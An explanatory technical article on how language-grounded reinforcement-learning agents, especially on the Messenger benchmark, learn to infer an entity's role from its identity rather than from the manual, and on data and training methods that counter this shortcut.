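# Entity identity and role in language-grounded agents: the spurious correlation, and the causal and invariance methods against it

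## What does it mean for an agent to confuse what a thing is with what it does?

A language-grounded agent is a program that acts in an environment and uses text about that environment to choose its actions. For example, an agent might play a small grid game and receive new written instructions before every round. In one round, the dog is the goal according to the instructions, and the agent wins by reaching it. But during training the dog was often an enemy and never the goal, so the agent avoids it and loses.

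Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) report a similar, real case in *Language-Guided World Models*. They trained a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what happens next in a game, without giving it any text. In one test game, a whale held a message that the player had to collect. The model treated the whale as an enemy, so it predicted the wrong reward and an early end to the game when the player touched it. That model had only its training games to rely on, so its error is less puzzling than the same error in agents that have the text and still rely on their training games. Current language-model agents also face this problem. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoleWorld* that rules about particular objects can fail when familiar objects serve other functions, as when the cows in a survival game turn hostile.

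An *entity* is an object in the agent's world, which the agent sees as a symbol, a name or an image. Its *identity* is which entity it is (dog, mage, plane), regardless of what it does in the current game. Its *role* is how it affects the agent's reward in that game. A *role assignment* is the pairing of entities with roles in one game, and the *manual* is the text that states those roles, usually along with how the entities move. *Grounding* means linking words in the manual to the entities they describe. An agent has an *identity–role shortcut* when it has learned to infer an entity's role from its identity instead of from the manual.

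Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. After each action, the environment returns a number, the *reward*. The agent chooses actions using its *policy*, π(a | o, Z), which gives the probability of action a given the agent's observation o and the manual Z. Training adjusts the policy over many thousands of games to increase the total reward. Nobody labels the dog as an enemy, but the agent loses a point for bumping into it. Training can reinforce any rule that raises the reward, including a rule to avoid dogs.

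*Zero-shot testing* then puts the finished agent into games it has never played, with no further training, and counts how many it wins.

### The rules of Messenger

Much of the evidence comes from the game Messenger. *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Narasimhan, 2021) introduced it to test whether an agent can learn grounding from reward alone. Later papers cite this work as Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, after the author list changed.

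The agent is a courier on a 10 by 10 grid. At each step it moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. The basic game also places three entities on the grid, chosen from twelve: bird, dog, fish, scientist, queen, thief, airplane, robot, ship, mage, sword and orb. One is the enemy, one is the message and one is the goal. Each entity chases the agent, flees from it or stands still. Choosing three entities from twelve and giving each a different role yields 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible games.

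The courier has to pick up the message and take it to the goal without touching the enemy. Picking up the message gives a reward of 0.5 and delivering it gives another 1, so a perfect game scores 1.5. Touching the enemy or reaching the goal without the message gives a reward of -1 and ends the game. An agent therefore has to identify which entity is the message, which is the goal and which is the enemy, because sorting them into good and bad is not enough.

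In the basic game, the manual has one description per entity. Wang and Narasimhan paid crowd workers to write the descriptions in their own words, so the airplane may be called a jet, an airliner, a flying machine or, occasionally, a "plan". On the grid, the airplane is only a number. The code's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Messenger-EMMA* (2021), gives the example of an agent that must learn from scratch to match the word "plane" to the symbol 2.

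The game comes in stages of rising difficulty.

| Stage | Entities | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three, each two steps from the agent | None |
| 2 | Three | In training, always one chasing, one fleeing and one immobile; at test, other combinations too, such as two chasers |
| 2-dev | Three | The training combination, at test as well |
| 3 | Five, including two look-alike enemies | Mixed, with no new combinations at test |

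In Stage 1, the agent makes a single choice of which entity to touch. In four fifths of games, it starts without the message and must touch the entity that has it. In the rest, it starts with the message and must touch the goal. The agent receives a reward of 1 for touching the right entity and −1 for anything else.

Stage 3 is much harder. The message and the goal each have a double, an enemy with the same symbol and name. The agent can tell them apart only by watching how each one moves and comparing that with the manual. The manual also contains a misleading sentence that gives the enemy's name with the wrong movement and the role of message or goal.

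*Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025) notes two places where the code departs from these rules. An agent that hits two enemies at once in stage 3 loses 2 points instead of 1, and an agent sometimes collides with an entity in a different cell. Nguyen and Lee judged that neither has much effect on what a policy learns.

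### Two games that look the same

Nguyen and Lee describe a game engine that, for each game, assigns roles and movements to a set of entities and supplies a matching manual. The grid never shows the roles. For example, two games can place a dog, a thief and a mage in the same three cells. In game A, the dog is the message, the thief is the enemy and the mage is the goal. In game B, the dog and the thief trade roles. The grids are identical, and only the manual and the reward function differ. The agent can't see the reward function, so it has to use the manual to tell the two games apart.

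A policy that ignores the manual and starts without the message in stage 1 sees the same grid in A and in B, so it is equally likely to walk to the dog in both. Walking to the dog wins A and loses B; walking to the thief does the reverse. The policy's average win rate across A and B is therefore at most one half, whatever its probability of choosing each, while an agent that reads the manual can win both.

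However, this argument assumes that training includes both games. If it includes only A, a policy that always walks to the dog wins every time, and the mistake doesn't show in its score. Wang and Narasimhan deliberately built such gaps into Messenger's training games by withholding one of the three roles from each entity until validation and testing.

### A correlation that need not last

In ordinary statistics, a *spurious correlation* is a correlation without a causal link. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which vary together because both depend on the phase of the moon. Altering the tide would not change the brightness.

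Machine learning often uses a more practical definition: the correlation holds in training and need not hold at test. In the version in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), the input splits into a core part and a spurious part, and y is the thing to predict:

```
P_train(core | y)     = P_test(core | y)
P_train(spurious | y) ≠ P_test(spurious | y)
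```

For Messenger, let y be an entity's role. The core part is the role words in the entity's description, and the spurious part is its identity. People describe a goal in much the same way in training and at test, as a vital target or a crucial aim, so the first line roughly holds. If goal is the role held out for the dog, then dogs make up none of the goals in training but some at test, so the second line holds too.

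A correlation of this kind in the data becomes a shortcut, in the terms of *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), when a model bases its decisions on it, which a model trained on that data may not do. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Tasks*, argue that a policy which learns its own internal summary of grid and text "inevitably" picks up irrelevant information about entities, and spurious correlations with it. That claim is stronger than their own stage 1 results support. EMMA, an earlier model that looks up each entity's description in the manual, won 85% of unseen stage 1 games with no special protection against such correlations, compared with 88% for their method. The gaps are wider in later stages, but there the entities' movements also cause difficulty.

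The causes can be drawn in two lines:

```
designer's choice → identity → symbol on the grid, name in the manual
designer's choice → role     → role words in the manual, reward
```

An entity's identity has no causal effect on reward. If a mage replaces the dog on the grid and in the manual but keeps the dog's role, touching the entity earns the same reward as before. Changing the dog's role does change the reward. Identity and role are correlated in the training games only because the designer, a common cause of both, used some pairings and left others out.

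Movement is a third attribute of an entity, besides identity and role, and it can also form accidental correlations. In the version of Messenger that Zhang and colleagues built for world models, the mage never stands still during training, so a model may well learn that mages cannot stand still.

The drawing also shows a difficulty with fixing the problem by hiding identity from the agent. Identity determines the name in the manual, so the agent needs it to find the right description. The agent should use identity only for that lookup.

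How much does identity give away about role? The usual measure is *mutual information*, the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. It is zero when the two are independent. The formula, which Peng and colleagues use as the basis of a training penalty, compares how often two values occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

```
I(X;Y) = average of log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]
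```

Suppose there are only two entities and two roles, all equally common.

- The dog is always the goal and the mage always the enemy: identity settles the role, and the mutual information is 1 bit.
- The dog and the mage each take each role half the time: identity reveals nothing, and the mutual information is 0 bits.

Training data like Messenger's falls in between. If three roles are equally common and each entity splits its games evenly between two of them, identity narrows three options to two, which provides log₂ 3 − log₂ 2, or about 0.58 bits, of information about the role. That is too little to tell an agent the dog's role in the current game, but enough for the agent to rule out the goal, which was the mistake in the opening example.

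### Three abilities behind one score

A lost game does not show why the agent failed. One of Messenger's descriptions begins "the crucial target is held by the wizard". To use it, an agent first has to match the description to the mage on its grid, which requires knowing that "wizard" refers to that symbol. It then has to infer from "crucial target" that the mage's role is goal. Finally, it has to act on that role by going to the mage only after it has the message. A failure at any of these steps can produce the same loss, but only failures at the last two would normally count as confusing what a thing is with what it does.

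Researchers can test the abilities separately by doing part of the agent's task for it. Wang and Narasimhan gave one agent the correct link between every description and its entity. In their original tests, this agent won 82% of unseen stage 2 games, while EMMA, which had to learn the links, won 79%. Finding the right description was evidently not what limited EMMA's performance in those games.

Another of their agents received the roles directly, as a row of integers showing which symbol had which role, so it had no language to interpret. It won 89% of its stage 1 training games but only 18% of the unseen ones. Poor reading cannot explain that drop, which Wang and Narasimhan attribute to overfitting, saying that the agent had memorised the role assignments from training. An agent that walked straight to one of the three entities at random would win about a third of the time, so this one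 seems to have been following wrong role assignments rather than guessing. The input format did make the task a little harder, though, because the integers arrived in a block beside the grid instead of being attached to the entities, and the network had to learn which integer went with which symbol.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on world models. They reduced each description to a bare form such as "mage fleeing goal", which removes nearly all the difficulty of reading. In their hardest setting, a model given these perfect summaries had 77% precision when predicting that some reward, good or bad, was coming. Their model that read the full descriptions reached 70%, and the one without text reached 15%. Reading therefore accounts for about seven of the 30 points separating the full-description model from perfect precision, and the other 23 remain even with perfect summaries. Some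 of those 23 probably come from misjudging where the entities would go, since that setting changes movements as well as roles.

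## How does training data tie identity to role, and how is the error measured?

An agent trains on only 44 of Messenger's 1,320 possible games. Researchers use another 32 for validation (checking progress during training and choosing between versions of a model) and a further 32 for the final test. The choice of games for each set creates the correlation between identity and role.

In the first version of their paper, from early 2021, Wang and Narasimhan write that each entity takes two of the three roles in training and that the third is reserved for validation and testing. In the published version, the rule covers only the message and the goal, so it is unclear whether an entity can be the enemy in both training and testing. *SILG* (Zhong, Hanjie and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that gives Messenger and four other environments a common interface. Zhong, Hanjie and colleagues describe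 the stricter rule, under which no entity-role pairing appears in both training and evaluation.

The number of games is evidence for the stricter rule. If that rule holds and each role is the held-out role of four entities, an evaluation game has four candidates for enemy, four others for message and four others for goal. That allows 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 games, which matches the total of 32 validation games and 32 test games.

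The total number of training games also fits the stricter rule. Wang and Narasimhan sort the twelve entities into three groups and never mix the groups in training. One group has the dog, the bird and the fish, another has the mage, the sword and the orb, and the third has the remaining six. If the held-out roles are spread evenly within each group, each small group allows two games. In the large group, each role has four candidates, which gives 64 combinations, but 24 of those use the same entity twice, leaving 40. The paper reports the same breakdown, with 4 games from the small groups and 40 from the large one, so the stricter rule very probably describes the real split. The calculations below assume it.

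### One entity, from training to test

Suppose the dog's held-out role is goal, the bird's is message and the fish's is enemy. Then only two training games and one evaluation game can use these three entities.

| Game | Dog | Bird | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, first game | Enemy | Goal | Message |
| Training, second game | Message | Enemy | Goal |
| Evaluation | Goal | Message | Enemy |

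In training, the dog is always either the enemy or the message, and the agent needs the manual to tell which. It needs little else from the manual, because once it knows the dog's role it can work out the roles of the other two entities. Every other trio in the training set also appears in exactly two games. An agent can therefore win all its training games by telling two manuals apart, without knowing which description belongs to which entity.

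In the stage 1 evaluation game, an agent that starts without the message must go to the bird. The bird was never the message in training, so an agent that relies on identity will choose the dog or the fish and lose. If the agent starts with the message, it must go to the dog, which was never the goal in training, so relying on identity loses again. A policy that followed this shortcut perfectly would win no evaluation games, while one that walked to a random entity would win a third of them and one that read the manual correctly would win them all.

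A stage 1 score far below a third therefore suggests that the agent is systematically choosing wrong entities. Zhong and colleagues call the split "adversarial" in *SILG*, which fits because every entity at test has the role that training taught the agent to rule out.

In Messenger's training games, no entity always has the same role, and the false lesson an agent could learn is closer to "a dog is never a goal" than to "a dog is always a goal", the example Nguyen and Lee give. Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan's conference slides on Messenger use a similarly strong illustration, in which a dog is good in training and bad at test, and a wizard is the reverse.

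An agent can't do well in training from identity alone. If it ignored the manual, it could win only half its games with 14 of the 22 training trios. It could do better with the other eight, in which one entity is the message in both games or one is the goal in both, but its best possible score on stage 1 training games would still be about 58%. Any agent that scores around 90% in training must be using the manual, or something else that tells it which game it is in. So the agents that fail this test have usually learned to use that extra information, but in a way that works only for familiar games.

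### What else changes at test

The evaluation games contain other new elements besides roles. By the same count as above, 54 of the 64 games mix entities from different groups, which never appeared on the same grid in training. The descriptions are also new. In the first version of their paper, Wang and Narasimhan train on 2,557 descriptions and reserve 652 each for validation and testing. Nguyen and Lee accordingly list three kinds of novelty in stage 1: new combinations of entities, new language and new role assignments. Stage 2 adds new movements.

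A drop in score between training and test can therefore have several causes. Unfamiliar wording or unfamiliar combinations of entities might leave an agent guessing. However, guessing would not explain a stage 1 score near zero, so the test score itself matters as much as the size of the drop.

The win rate also doesn't show which entity a losing agent touched. In stage 1, an agent that relies on the shortcut and doesn't have the message should go to an entity that was sometimes the message in training. Logging the first entity touched would separate that error from running out of time or wandering about, both of which also count as losses.

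A smaller problem is that the validation games contain the same new pairings as the test games, because each entity has only one role left to hold out. Choosing the version of a model with the best validation score therefore selects for success on those pairings, even though the agent never trains on them. This probably raises the final score somewhat. *SILG* selected its models this way, and its basic model still won no test games.

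### Words and symbols that appear together

The choice of training games creates another regularity, between the words in the manual and the symbols on the grid. This regularity affects grounding but does not directly involve roles.

The queen belongs to the group of six. Whenever her symbol is on the grid, the manual describes her, but it describes the ship in only two fifths of those games because her companions vary. An agent could therefore work out which words refer to her symbol by counting how often words and symbols appear together, without making a move. Wang and Narasimhan call these *multi-combination* games.

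The dog, the bird and the fish, by contrast, always appear together. Whenever the dog's symbol is on the grid, the manual contains "bird" and "fish" as well as "dog", so the agent can't match words to symbols by counting how often they occur together. In these *single-combination* games, it has to learn the link by playing. Suppose it has the message, touches an entity and receives a reward of 1. If the manual describes the dog as the goal, and the agent already understands the words for a goal, it can infer that the symbol it touched is the dog. There are only four single-combination games, so the training program picks one of them a quarter of the time to give the agent enough practice.

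The co-occurrence of words and symbols helps the agent because it still holds at test. The queen's symbol still appears with the word "queen", whatever her role. The correlation between identity and role does not hold at test. Matching symbols to words and identifying roles are worth testing separately, because an agent may succeed at one and fail at the other.

Wang and Narasimhan's *naive Bayes* baseline shows how far counting goes. It first counts how often each word appears in a manual while a given entity is on the grid. It then scores a description against each entity present:

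```
P(word | entity)        = count(word, entity) / count(all words, entity)
P(description | entity) = product of P(word | entity) over its words
```

It uses Bayes' rule to assign the description to the most probable entity given those words. The rest of the agent then learns from reward how to act on the description attached to each entity. The counts come from 1.5 million episodes.

On multi-combination games, this method matched more than 99% of the training descriptions to the right entity, and the agent won 97% of its stage 1 training games. On single-combination games, it won only 51%. In stage 2, it won 85% of multi-combination games and 22% of single-combination games. These are all training games, with role assignments that the agent had seen many times, so held-out roles cannot have caused the gap. In single-combination games, the agent could not tell which description went with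 which entity. Its 51% win rate in stage 1 is close to the 50% that an agent would get by always walking to the same entity in each trio, which wins one of the trio's two games.

EMMA's stage 1 training score on single-combination games doesn't by itself show that the agent learned the links by playing, though Wang and Narasimhan interpret its results that way. Another of their baselines, the *bag of sentences*, averages the vectors for all the descriptions into one and has no mechanism for matching descriptions to entities. It still won 90% of these games in stage 1, slightly more than EMMA's 87%, because telling two manuals apart was enough to win. Stage 2 is more informative. There, the bag of sentences won only 2.4% of its single-combination training games, while EMMA won 95%.

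### Agents that master the training games and fail on new ones

The model that fails most severely is txt2π, which Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2019) built for a different reading game in *RTFM*. It turns the text and the grid into numerical features and passes them through a series of layers. In each layer, the text features rescale and shift the grid features, and vice versa. The final layers choose the action. The features for a grid cell begin with the entity's symbol, so the entity's identity remains available to the policy throughout.

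In Messenger's stage 2, txt2π won 94% of training games and 0.3% of test games. The table compares this with Wang and Narasimhan's simpler baselines. Each figure is an average over three training runs with different random seeds. The *game-ID* agent from the previous section received the roles as a row of integers and had no text.

| Agent | Stage | Training games won | Test games won |
|---|---|---|---|
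| txt2π | 2 | 94% | 0.3% |
| Game-ID | 1 | 89% | 18% |
| Game-ID | 2 | 3.6% | 5.2% |
| Bag of sentences | 1 | 90% | 6.7% |
| Bag of sentences | 2 | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| Naive Bayes | 2 | 69% | 41% |

txt2π's score of 0.3% is below the roughly 5% that the game-ID agent and the bag of sentences won on the same test, even though those two had learned almost nothing in stage 2 training. Training made txt2π excellent at familiar games but worse than both of them at unfamiliar ones. Stage 2 also changes the movements at test, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of roles. But new movements seem unlikely to explain the whole collapse, especially since a closely related model failed in stage 1, where nothing moves.

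That model is the Symbolic Interactive Reader, which Zhong and colleagues built for *SILG* using the same kind of layer as txt2π. Its basic version won no Messenger test games in any of five training runs. They report that it quickly overfitted to assumptions such as the dog being the message. A version with several additions, including a pretrained language model and attention modelled on EMMA's, won 31% of games. That is still no better than walking to an entity at random, and the human expert won every game.

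The game-ID agent's stage 1 result shows most clearly that having the right information is not enough. Its row of integers specified the roles completely, but for any trio, that row took only two forms in training, one for each of the trio's two games. The network could memorise what to do for each form, such as "when the row looks like this, go to the dog", without learning that a particular integer means *message* regardless of which entity it belongs to. Nothing in the training games forced it to learn that general rule. At test, the row for the same trio takes a third form, which a memorised table does not contain.

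The agent's average of 18% lies between the 0% expected from following the shortcut perfectly and the roughly 33% expected from choosing at random. The standard deviation is 8.2 points across only three runs, so it is hard to say how consistently the agent followed its old assignments. The bag-of-sentences model comes closer to following the shortcut perfectly, with an average of 6.7% and a standard deviation of 2.8 points. It received the text and evidently used it in training, because ignoring the text would have capped its score at about 58%.

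The naive Bayes agent's result is harder to interpret. It lost 28 points between training and test in stage 2, but Wang and Narasimhan attribute its weakness to the entities from single-combination games, which it never learned to ground. Those entities reappear at test in new combinations, so the drop may have little to do with remembered roles.

### Why a low stage 2 score can mean very little

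Stage 2 provides almost no evidence about whether the game-ID agent and the bag of sentences generalise, because they won only 3.6% and 2.1% of their *training* games. Their test scores were close to their training scores, but a small gap is evidence of robustness only if the training score is high, since an agent that hasn't learned to play has no role assignments to carry over to new games.

In the first version of the paper, changing the entities' movements alone raised the scores of two agents that could barely play, without making them better at reading roles. The stage 2 test then had two chasing entities instead of one, and the game-ID agent won 15% of its games, about four times its training score. On a companion test with new roles but the training movements, the same agent won 3.5%. The bag of sentences won 16% on the stage 2 test and 1.7% on the companion test. Both agents may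 have won more often on the stage 2 test because more entities came to them.

According to the code's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the developers added more movement combinations to the stage 2 test in June 2021. Scores from before and after that date are therefore not directly comparable, and the 15% above became 5.2% in the later results.

Nguyen and Lee retrained Dynalang, an agent that learns a world model from text and observations without explicitly linking descriptions to entities, and found that it won almost no test games in any of Messenger's three main stages. They suspect it failed because it lacks that explicit link. However, their comparison includes only test win rates, and a near-zero rate could equally mean that the agent memorised roles or that it never learned the game.

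### RTFM, where identity gives nothing away

Txt2π did far better in Read to Fight Monsters (RTFM), the game it was designed for. In RTFM, the agent has to pick up the right weapon and defeat the right monster. A typical game has a fire goblin, a poison bat, a fanatical sword and an arcane hammer on the grid, and the goal is to defeat the Order of the Forest. The agent learns from a document that goblins belong to that team in this game and that fanatical weapons beat fire monsters, so it must take the sword, avoid the bat and fight the goblin. The reward is 1 for winning and −1 for losing.

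For every episode, the game randomly reassigns monsters to teams and weapon types to elements, then picks a team for the agent to defeat. Every monster is a target in some episodes and a distraction in others. Knowing that a monster is a goblin therefore reveals essentially nothing about whether to fight it, so the mutual information between identity and role is about zero.

Zhong and colleagues split RTFM into training and evaluation games so that no complete assignment of monsters, teams, weapon types and elements, out of more than two million possible, occurs in both. Individual pairings still recur. An agent may never have seen a particular set of rules, but it has seen goblins in the Order of the Forest many times, and in the other teams too. The evaluation games are new draws from the same distribution as the training games.

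Under these conditions, txt2π won 84% of training games and 83% of evaluation games in the simplest version, averaged over five runs. In the full version on a small grid, with moving monsters and more varied text, it won 65% and 55%. The gap in this harder version is much smaller than the fall from 94% to 0.3%, though the results varied a great deal between runs.

Peng and colleagues describe RTFM in two incompatible ways. They write in explaining their method that an entity's role assignments do not overlap between training and test in either RTFM or Messenger, but when describing their experiments, they say that RTFM's test games follow the training distribution and only Messenger's role assignments shift. The second description matches how RTFM generates its games.

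*SILG* offers the closest comparison between the two environments, because it uses one basic model design for both and trains it separately on each. The model won 88.8% of RTFM test games and none of Messenger's. The split may not account for the whole difference, since Messenger is also harder to ground. In RTFM, the word "goblin" appears both on the grid and in the document, whereas Messenger shows a number and its manual can use any synonym. But grounding difficulty alone would not explain winning no games, because an agent that merely failed to connect words with numbers would have to guess, and would win some games by guessing.

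A cleaner comparison would keep the game the same and vary only whether the roles are familiar. Messenger's original split has no such control, because the 44 training games use every permitted role assignment within the three groups. The split lacks games that mix entities from different groups but keep their roles familiar, such as one where the dog is the enemy and the queen and the ship have roles they had in training. Zhang and colleagues later added such a test to their version of Messenger, using new trios in which each entity keeps a role and a movement from training.

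## Why does a learner memorise roles when it could read them, and what data prevents it?

Suppose the bird has the message, the dog is the goal and the mage is the enemy in every training game, and the manual always states these roles correctly. One policy reads the manual to find out where to go. Another ignores the manual and always goes to the bird, then to the dog, and avoids the mage. Both take the same actions and earn the same reward in training. Reinforcement learning changes a policy only through the reward, so more training on these games can't favour the policy that reads. The two policies act differently only in games outside the training set, such as one where the dog is the enemy.

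This is an *identification problem*, because the training data fit more than one rule and more data of the same kind would fit all of them equally well. Meta-learning, which trains models to pick up a new task from a few examples, has the same problem. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019) explains that most meta-learning methods need training tasks that are *mutually exclusive*, meaning that no single model can solve all of them at once. Otherwise the model can ignore the examples that come with each task. In Messenger, two games are mutually exclusive if their grids look identical but require different actions.

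For an agent that already knows an entity's identity, the number of bits that the manual adds about its role is the *conditional mutual information*:

```
I(role; manual | identity) = H(role | identity) − H(role | identity, manual)
```

H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. A correct manual leaves no uncertainty about the role, so the last term is zero, and the information the manual adds equals the uncertainty about the role that remains once the entity is known. If each entity always has the same role, the manual adds 0 bits, so reading it doesn't help. If each entity has each of two roles in half its games, as in Messenger's training set, the manual adds 1 bit. With three equally common roles, it would add about 1.58 bits.

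### Why a little variation may not be enough

Now suppose the dog is the goal in 95% of training games and the enemy in the other 5%. The policy that reads earns more reward in only one game out of 20. A policy that always goes to the dog already wins the other 19, so training on those games does little to change it.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, proved a version of this for small transformers, networks in which each position in a sequence can draw information from earlier positions. Their network sees several pairs of tokens (units of text, such as words), then the first half of a pair, and has to supply the second half. It can copy the partner from earlier in the sequence, or recall the partner that usually goes with that token. In their experiments recall developed first, since it takes only one component,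 while copying takes three that work together. Once recall is in place, the part of the training signal that builds the copying mechanism shrinks to this fraction of its normal size:

```
f_r + (1 − f_r) × f_v
```

Here f_r is the share of cases with a rare token, which the network has never seen before and so can't recall, and f_v is the share of the remaining cases in which the usual partner is wrong. With no rare tokens, the signal falls to 5% of its strength if the usual partner is wrong 5% of the time, and to 50% if it is wrong half the time. Copying can still develop, but later. The theorem covers simplified networks that predict tokens, so these percentages don't carry over to agents that play games. The reasoning probably does, because an agent that already wins a game from memory learns little about reading from it.

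In Messenger's training games, memorising a single role per entity fails about half the time, so training strongly favours using the manual. But a policy that only tells each trio's two manuals apart earns the same training reward as one that really reads, so the identification problem recurs for whole games. Giving each entity several roles discourages memorising roles, but a large number of games is needed to discourage memorising the games themselves.

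### Memory in the weights and information in the context

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied which training data lead a network to use the information in its input. They distinguish *in-weights learning*, which slowly stores information in the network's parameters, from *in-context learning*, which uses information in the input without changing any parameters. An agent relies on in-weights learning if it avoids dogs because dogs used to be enemies, and on in-context learning if it takes the dog's role from the manual, although it also needs its weights to know what the words mean.

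Their networks were trained on characters from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence had eight labelled drawings, followed by one that the network had to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so when the last character had already appeared in the sequence, the network could get the right answer either by copying the label from the sequence or by recalling it from earlier training.

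The researchers tested the two strategies separately. To measure in-context learning, they showed the network two unfamiliar characters, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, then asked it to label one of them. Guessing would be right half the time. To measure in-weights learning, they used familiar characters that did not appear earlier in the sequence, so only labels memorised in training could help.

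Four changes to the training data increased in-context learning. The right-hand column compares them with Messenger.

| Change that increased in-context learning | Messenger's training games |
|---|---|
| More sequences in which the answer appears in the context | The manual describes every entity in every game |
| More classes of character, from 100 up to 12,800 | 12 entities and 44 games |
| Several possible labels per character, consistent within a sequence | Two roles per entity |
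| More variation between drawings of the same character | The same symbol for an entity every time |

Messenger does well on the first row and badly on the second and fourth. In the Omniglot experiments, in-context learning emerged only when the answer often appeared in the context and there were also many classes. A dozen entities would be very few by this standard, though Omniglot labels and Messenger roles are different enough that no exact threshold applies to both.

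In most of these experiments, networks that got better at one kind of learning got worse at the other, but moderately skewed class frequencies let them do both. Networks used the context and memorised nothing when all 12,800 classes were equally common, but when a handful of classes dominated, they memorised those and stopped using the context. The best balance came at a *Zipf exponent* of 1, where the second most common class is half as frequent as the first and the third is a third as frequent, which is roughly the skew found in human languages. An agent that reads manuals might therefore keep using them if it meets many rare entities, even if a few entities have habitual roles.

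Architecture mattered as well as data. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward, never did better than chance at in-context learning on the same data, even with matched size and a broad search over training settings.

Longer training can also undo the benefit. Chan, Santoro and colleagues saw some networks use the context at first and later shift towards memory. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that in-context learning persisted if the examples in the context matched the query exactly. Manuals rarely contain anything close to an exact match, so it would be sensible to track an agent's score on held-out roles throughout training in case it stops relying on the manual.

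All of these networks learned from correct answers, not from trial and error. In reinforcement learning, *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Gershman, Kleiman-Weiner and Carvalho, 2026) found that agents trained on more diverse tasks started new sets of tasks at close to their old level of performance, even when the structure of the best policy had changed. But too much diversity made the agents worse at further learning, and their success on new tasks levelled off. This is a problem for agents that have to keep learning after deployment, but it matters less for zero-shot tests like Messenger's, where learning has stopped.

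### A clean symbol and a messy manual

A learner should rely more on memory when the manual is hard to understand. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024; a different Chan) formalises this with a simple model. The model has one predictor that memorises an answer for each item and another that averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query. For each input, it uses whichever predictor has the lower expected error.

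The memorising predictor improves with practice. With C possible answers and N examples of an item, its error above the best achievable level is roughly:

```
(C − 1)/2 × log(N)/N
```

By contrast, if some of the labels in the context are irrelevant and the predictor that uses the context can focus only so sharply on the right one, its error never falls below a certain floor, however long it trains. With the paper's illustrative constants, the floor is about 0.02 for two possible answers and a context of eight labels, one of them irrelevant. If an item always has the same answer, the memorising predictor gets below that after somewhere between one and two hundred examples. More irrelevant labels raise the floor, so the memorising predictor needs fewer examples to get below it. This also offers one explanation for why in-context learning can fade, because items that were once too rare to memorise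 eventually appear often enough.

Chan, Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in a full language model. When they fine-tuned Gemini Nano, a small Google model, to memorise certain facts, it became worse at using the context.

Messenger's inputs favour memory in this way. Each entity appears on the grid as a fixed symbol, which is easy to memorise. Its description is part of a manual that averages 30 to 60 words, and the descriptions together use 1,125 different words, according to the published version of the Messenger paper by Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan. Early in training, before the agent can match words to symbols, most of the manual is effectively irrelevant context. The Omniglot drawings had the opposite effect, because greater variety made each character harder to recognise, which hurt memory more than use of the context.

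An easy manual is not enough to prevent memorisation, though. The game-ID agent had no language to decipher and still seems to have memorised its few training games.

### Explanations that steer the choice of feature

If two rules earn the same reward, another training signal might distinguish them. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, with agents that had to find the odd one out among four objects.

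In training, the correct object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn full reward by attending to any one of these. At test, the researchers gave one object a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. The fourth had no unique feature. The agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to use.

One group of agents trained on reward alone. The other groups also had to produce short explanations of what they encountered, such as "Correct, it is uniquely green." The explanations mentioned only colour for one group, only shape for another and only texture for a third. The explanations contained no instructions, and the agents didn't need them at test.

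Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature. Those trained with explanations chose by the explained feature more than 85% of the time, whichever feature it was. The relationship between features and reward was the same for every group, so the explanations must have caused the difference. Each condition had three training runs.

A similar signal for Messenger might have the agent predict a sentence after each collision, such as "that was the enemy, because the manual describes the dog as an adversary". Someone would have to know in advance that the manual is the right basis for the decision, and a program would have to generate a correct sentence for each event. In Lampinen and colleagues' tasks, the simulator generated the explanations automatically. Explanations unrelated to the scene did not help.

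They also found that explanations did not help when agents received them as inputs instead of having to predict them, probably because an input is easier to ignore. A manual is also an input, but this result doesn't mean that manuals are useless. The odd-one-out tasks could be solved without any language, while a Messenger agent needs its manual to win consistently.

In a further experiment, the agents could find out the relevant feature for themselves. A "magic wand" let them change one object's colour, shape or texture in each of three practice trials before a final trial worth ten times as much. Only agents trained with explanations learned to run these experiments. Messenger offers no such practice, since touching the wrong entity usually ends the game.

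### Shuffling roles among entities

The most direct remedy is to change the training games so that identity no longer predicts role:

1. Keep the entities, their positions and their movements.
2. Assign the roles at random.
3. Rewrite the manual to match.
4. Run the game with the new rewards.

*Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) describes the general principle. Ordinary data augmentation, such as rotating a photograph of a cat, alters an input without changing its label. Meta-augmentation keeps the input and alters the label, both in the examples that define the task and in the answer the model has to give, so the model can get the answer only by using the examples.

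Three entities can be assigned three roles in six ways, and each entity has each role in two of them. If all six assignments are equally common, an agent that ignores the manual can win only a third of stage 1 games, compared with up to about 58% of Messenger's original training games. Shuffling roles across all twelve entities would also raise the number of games from 44 to 1,320, making them harder to memorise one by one.

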